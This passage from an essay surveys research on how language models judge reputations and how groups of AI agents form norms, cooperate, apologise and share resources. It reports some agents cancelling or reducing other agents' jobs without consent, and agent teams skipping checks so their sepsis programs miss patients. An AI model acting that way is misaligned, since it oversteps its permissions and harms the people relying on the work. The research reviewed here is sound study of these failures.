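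Murukannaiah and Ajmeri divide the remaining work into designing a system that reflects its stakeholders' values and designing agents that function well within it. Agents can function well in a system that reflects those values badly. In the community where sons decide about their mothers' treatment, for example, everyone knows who must inform whom, and a robot could easily find a basis for its decisions. The approach is a good way to find out which demands apply to a machine, but it still needs an independent reason why the machine should respect them.

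### What a model's verdicts would do to a population

Reputation directly links the ethics of individuals to the morality of groups, because one person's moral judgment can give another person a reason to act. In indirect reciprocity, people help those whom others judge to be good, so someone who helps a stranger may later get help from a third person.

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) collected such verdicts from 21 language models and calculated what would happen to a population that adopted them. Each of their 43,200 prompts described a donor who either helped or refused to help a recipient, for instance with money or food. The prompt also told the model whether it already thought the recipient good or bad, and asked it to call the donor good or bad. Each of the four combinations of action and recipient had 10,800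 prompts, which varied the names, the wording and the kind of help. The shares of favourable verdicts in the four combinations together describe the model's norm.

All the models except Llama 2 7B broadly judged it good to help good recipients and bad to refuse them. Their judgments differed for bad recipients, where there are four consistent ways to judge the donor. The last column below shows how often donors would help under each norm if everyone followed it.

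| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

These figures are for a population of 100 people. Each person always helps, never helps, or helps only those with a good reputation, and tends to copy whoever does best. Help is worth five times what the donor gives up to the person who receives it. People occasionally make mistakes.

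Stern judging does best because people who refuse to help a cheat keep their good reputation and people who help one lose it. Simple standing is more lenient towards people who help everyone, and cheats can survive on their help. Under image scoring, people who refuse to help a cheat look like cheats. Under shunning, a donor who deals with a bad person gets a bad reputation whether or not she helps, so bad reputations spread.

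Most of the language models fell between image scoring and simple standing, a range that would produce cooperation in roughly 50% to 75% of encounters. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Small departures from a norm can make a large difference to cooperation. GPT-4o seemed close to simple standing, but it sometimes approved of donors who had refused to help a good person, and its norm supported little cooperation.

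The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations. Within most families, newer and larger models were closer to simple standing than older ones, but we cannot infer from this how today's models would judge.

### When people keep their opinions to themselves

The figures in the table apply when everyone shares the same opinion of each person, as with a public rating on a website. When Pires and colleagues let people hold private opinions, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm fell almost to zero.

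The reason is that under stern judging, one disagreement leads to another. Suppose Ann thinks Carl is good, Ben thinks he is bad, and both see Dora help him. Ann approves of Dora and Ben disapproves. If Dora had refused to help, their verdicts would have been reversed. Either way, their disagreement about Carl leads them to disagree about Dora, and later about anyone who deals with her.

We can work out how fast this happens. Let *d* be the share of people about whom two observers disagree, and suppose each observer misremembers 1% of verdicts, as in the model. The chance that exactly one of them makes a mistake is *x* = 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%. If observers then judge everyone again, the new level of disagreement is:

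*d′ = d + x(1 − 2d)*

Observers who start in complete agreement disagree about the reputations of a quarter of the population after 17 rounds, and the share keeps rising towards half. At half, reputations are random. People who help only those they think good then help half the time and receive help half the time. If the helper loses 1 point and the recipient gains 5, someone who follows this rule earns 2 points on average from one turn in each role (2.5 − 0.5). Someone who never helps has the same random reputation and earns 2.5, so cheating spreads.

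Image scoring avoids the problem because observers consider only what the donor did. Ann and Ben would both approve of Dora and disagree about only 2% of people. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm was close to image scoring, and that norm supported moderate cooperation with or without shared reputations. The best norm for a machine to apply therefore depends on how people share information, so nobody could identify it by testing the machine alone.

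Pires and colleagues also told some models that their goal was to maximise cooperation. This moved the models towards image scoring, which is a good choice when opinions are private but worse than simple standing when they are public. Other instructions had unpredictable effects. When Llama 3.1 8B was told to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did, it rated every donor as bad, even those who had helped good people.

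The calculation links a single machine's judgement to a group's conduct, but it relies on the strong assumption that everybody consults the same model and accepts its verdict completely. Nearly all the models' verdicts also varied with the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, so a model used by everybody could spread the same prejudice throughout the group.

A community whose members often help each other can still be unjust. In the community of sons, the nurse who keeps mothers' secrets has a bad reputation. Under stern judging, a colleague would lose her own good reputation by swapping shifts with the nurse and keep it by refusing. Stern judging, the norm that supports the most cooperation, would therefore also be very effective at isolating a reformer.

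### Groups of language models

Other researchers have let the models interact. In an experiment by Ashery and colleagues (2025), which Anagnou and Salge discuss, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs and each picked one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings. The populations settled on a shared name, and they favoured certain names even where single agents showed no such preference. One possible explanation is that an agent with an empty memory picks all names equally often, but gives up some more readily than others after a mismatch. Many meetings would amplify this bias, but testing one agent's first choice wouldn't reveal it.

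In a follow-up with pairs of words, Flint and colleagues (2026) found that interaction could strengthen, create or even reverse an individual preference. Above a certain population size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word, so the convention was no longer a norm by Anagnou and Salge's tests.

Cooperation also depends on the model. Vallinder and Hughes had groups of twelve agents decide how much to give each other, and let the better-scoring half pass advice to the next generation. Over ten generations, giving rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among copies of GPT-4o. Groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. All three models date from 2024, and runs of the same model could differ a lot. In a separate experiment, Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) told agents to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten groups, almost every agent ended up cheating,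 and those that punished cheats were punished themselves.

Anagnou and Salge object that researchers in such experiments usually decide what is at stake for the agents, for example by telling them to maximise their points. The results then follow largely from the scoring. These results show that language models can sustain a norm, but not which norms the models would form for themselves.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, partly avoided this problem by not telling agents how their fishing in a shared lake would affect their payoffs, so the agents had to learn from results. They could also punish each other, and they voted on a rule for the group. When fish bred quickly, groups running DeepSeek-R1 often lasted the full 50 rounds, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lasted about 30. With several smaller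 models, groups that began with selfish principles outlasted altruistic ones, because some altruists caught too little and starved. When fish bred slowly, altruistic groups of the larger models lasted longer than selfish ones. Whether a principle like "Preserve the lake for future generations" helped a group last therefore depended on how quickly the fish bred and on the model.

A group's rules also affected how long it lasted. Groups with neither a common rule nor information about how others were doing lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 overall. Selfish groups that could vote on a rule but not learn from successful neighbours lasted 38.

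### Apologies between machines

The evolutionary models suggested that an apology supports cooperation only if the apologiser sacrifices something. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested recent language models. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision, and then chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

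GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised for their own defections and rarely apologised when they had cooperated. After apologising for defecting against a cooperative partner, Gemini cooperated 99% of the time, but the partner cooperated only 46% of the time. Both were copies of Gemini, so the same model behaved differently depending on whether it had given or received the apology. Knowing that a model cooperates after apologising therefore does not tell us whether two copies of it will reconcile.

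Mistral Large 3 often apologised when it was the victim. In 30 trials without information about earlier rounds, both copies apologised after one had cheated the other, and both then defected. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated in 49% of cases when it had apologised and in 94% when it hadn't. The models chose whether to apologise, so these figures don't show that apologising caused the difference, but they are a good reason not to treat an apology as a sign that the model will cooperate.

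In a second experiment, an agent could add compensation to its apology by taking on some of its partner's penalty points. After one agent defected against a cooperator, apologies with compensation from GPT-5.5 and Gemini led to mutual cooperation, but those from Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral did not. The experiment ended after the next choice, so the transferred points did not affect any later payoff. The agents were therefore responding to a description of a sacrifice, which is weaker evidence than a response to a real one.

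### Teams in which nobody is responsible

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model and shared a goal. One task was to write a program that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of the 28 cases and keep average spending to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so catching 27 cases, the minimum required, means spending at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both targets and had to decide how far to sacrifice one for the other.

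With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases that programs caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of one manager and eight programmers wrote them than when a single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. Neither a model's general ability nor its performance on one task predicted how a team would do on another.

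Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in human bystanders since the 1960s. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely to test all of it on real data, notice that it would miss sick patients, and fix it. In the sepsis task, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents, although the evidence was weaker for the news task.

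Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to give everyone a written safety specification. This fits well with Strawson's account of duty, in which duties often go with positions. Nobody in the original teams held a position that carried the duty to keep the whole system safe.

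The study covers only Claude models. It also treats the single agent's choice as the standard, although a hospital that has to pay for other patients too might reasonably choose differently.

### Loyal agents and poor results

Agents that work for different people can also fail at a task they are capable of doing because they lack a shared rule about whose claim comes first. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, one agent that serves everyone, with teams in which each person has her own agent. In one setting, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, so the clinic had to move someone with a routine appointment. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator got the urgent patient seen on time and rebooked the other patient in 84% of cases. Separate agents did so in 71%, and often failed by booking the urgent patient for a later day. When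 Paliskara and colleagues gave all the agents explicit instructions, including a rule that urgent patients must get a visit that day, the separate agents' figure rose to 95%.

When agents shared a computing budget, the proportion of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything also fell, from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or reduced other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it. A developer who judged agents only by the group's output would therefore reward them for interfering with each other's jobs.

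Sometimes a group of identical agents does badly simply because they all act alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When an added sentence warned the agents that others might follow a routing tip, they crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people took the emptier road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

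The old moral question "what if everyone did that?" is mostly a thought experiment when a person asks it, because other people will do something different. But a thousand copies of one model with the same information will probably act alike, so the answer is close to a forecast of what they will do.

Tests of individual agents can predict some group outcomes, however. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents with nine jobs could use one facility with room for six and another with room for two. After seeing the same report of a success, every agent in some groups chose the larger facility, so those groups completed six jobs instead of eight. Each agent's probability of choosing each option was enough to predict the average loss when the choices were treated as independent. To make such predictions, tests of individual agents need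 to reproduce the information that the group will share, which a questionnaire about an agent's values is unlikely to do.

### From machine advice back to human norms

Pires and colleagues' calculation matters for human society only if people adopt machines' moral verdicts. A 2023 study by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues offers some early evidence that they do. It showed 767 Americans a trolley dilemma with advice from ChatGPT, which argued for sacrificing one person to save five in some answers and against it in others. People's judgements shifted towards the advice they read, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. The study used an early version of ChatGPT and an unfamiliar dilemma. People may be easier to sway on such a dilemma than on a more familiar question, such as whether to keep a friend's secret.

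A 2026 study by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the Wharton School suggests that such influence extends beyond moral questions. Participants solved reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. Compared with people who had no assistant, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Bad moral advice is harder to detect than a wrong answer to a puzzle, which a careful person can check, but people may also hold their moral views more firmly than their first guess at a puzzle.

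Other evidence suggests some resistance to machines' moral judgements. In a "moral Turing test" from 2024, Basile Garcia, Crystal Qian and Stefano Palminteri had 230 people read moral judgements by humans and language models, guess which were which, and say whether they agreed. Participants agreed more with the models' judgements overall, but less with those they believed a machine had written. This may be a bias against AI, or people may have attributed judgements they disliked to machines. Krügel and colleagues chose which participants to tell that the advice came from a chatbot, which avoids this ambiguity, and found that knowing the source did little to reduce the advice's influence.

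All three studies measure what individuals think after reading an answer. A social norm also depends on what people believe others do and expect. If a chatbot persuades half a town that a daughter has no right to hear about her mother's tablets, the norm may not change as long as everyone assumes their neighbours still disagree. The norm could also change without the chatbot persuading anyone, if people came to believe that everyone else was following its advice.

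### What a better link would need

Computing power is one limit. Running the 74 scenarios in Paliskara and colleagues' benchmark once with Opus 5 teams means processing about 3.4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Researchers who want large populations therefore simplify the agents. Pires and colleagues reduced each model to four numbers, and Flint and colleagues replaced running models with simulated agents that chose words according to recorded probabilities. These shortcuts are sensible, but the simplified agents can't change their positions in response to an argument, so simulations large enough to study evolution leave out moral reasoning.

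None of these studies measured how often people ask a chatbot to judge someone they know, or whether they pass its verdict on. A field experiment could give similar communities different assistants and survey members before and after about what they think is right, what they believe others do and whom they would blame. It would have to run long enough to detect a change in norms, and by then developers might have replaced the assistants.

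More data would not settle what counts as success. Pires and colleagues measure how often people help, Gupta and colleagues measure how long a group survives, and Paliskara and colleagues mainly measure how well a group meets its members' requests or uses a shared resource. A community could score well on all these measures while denying mothers any say in their own treatment.

Sileno and Zurek use contractualism to connect individuals with groups, as an account of how an agent comes to understand a group's requirement and then accepts or rejects it. They are right to do so, because contractualism gives each member a chance to object, which a model of imitation does not. But they leave the procedures to future work, and the idea of acceptance is doubtful for machines. A company can train its agents to accept almost any rule, so their agreement would not be evidence that the rule is fair.
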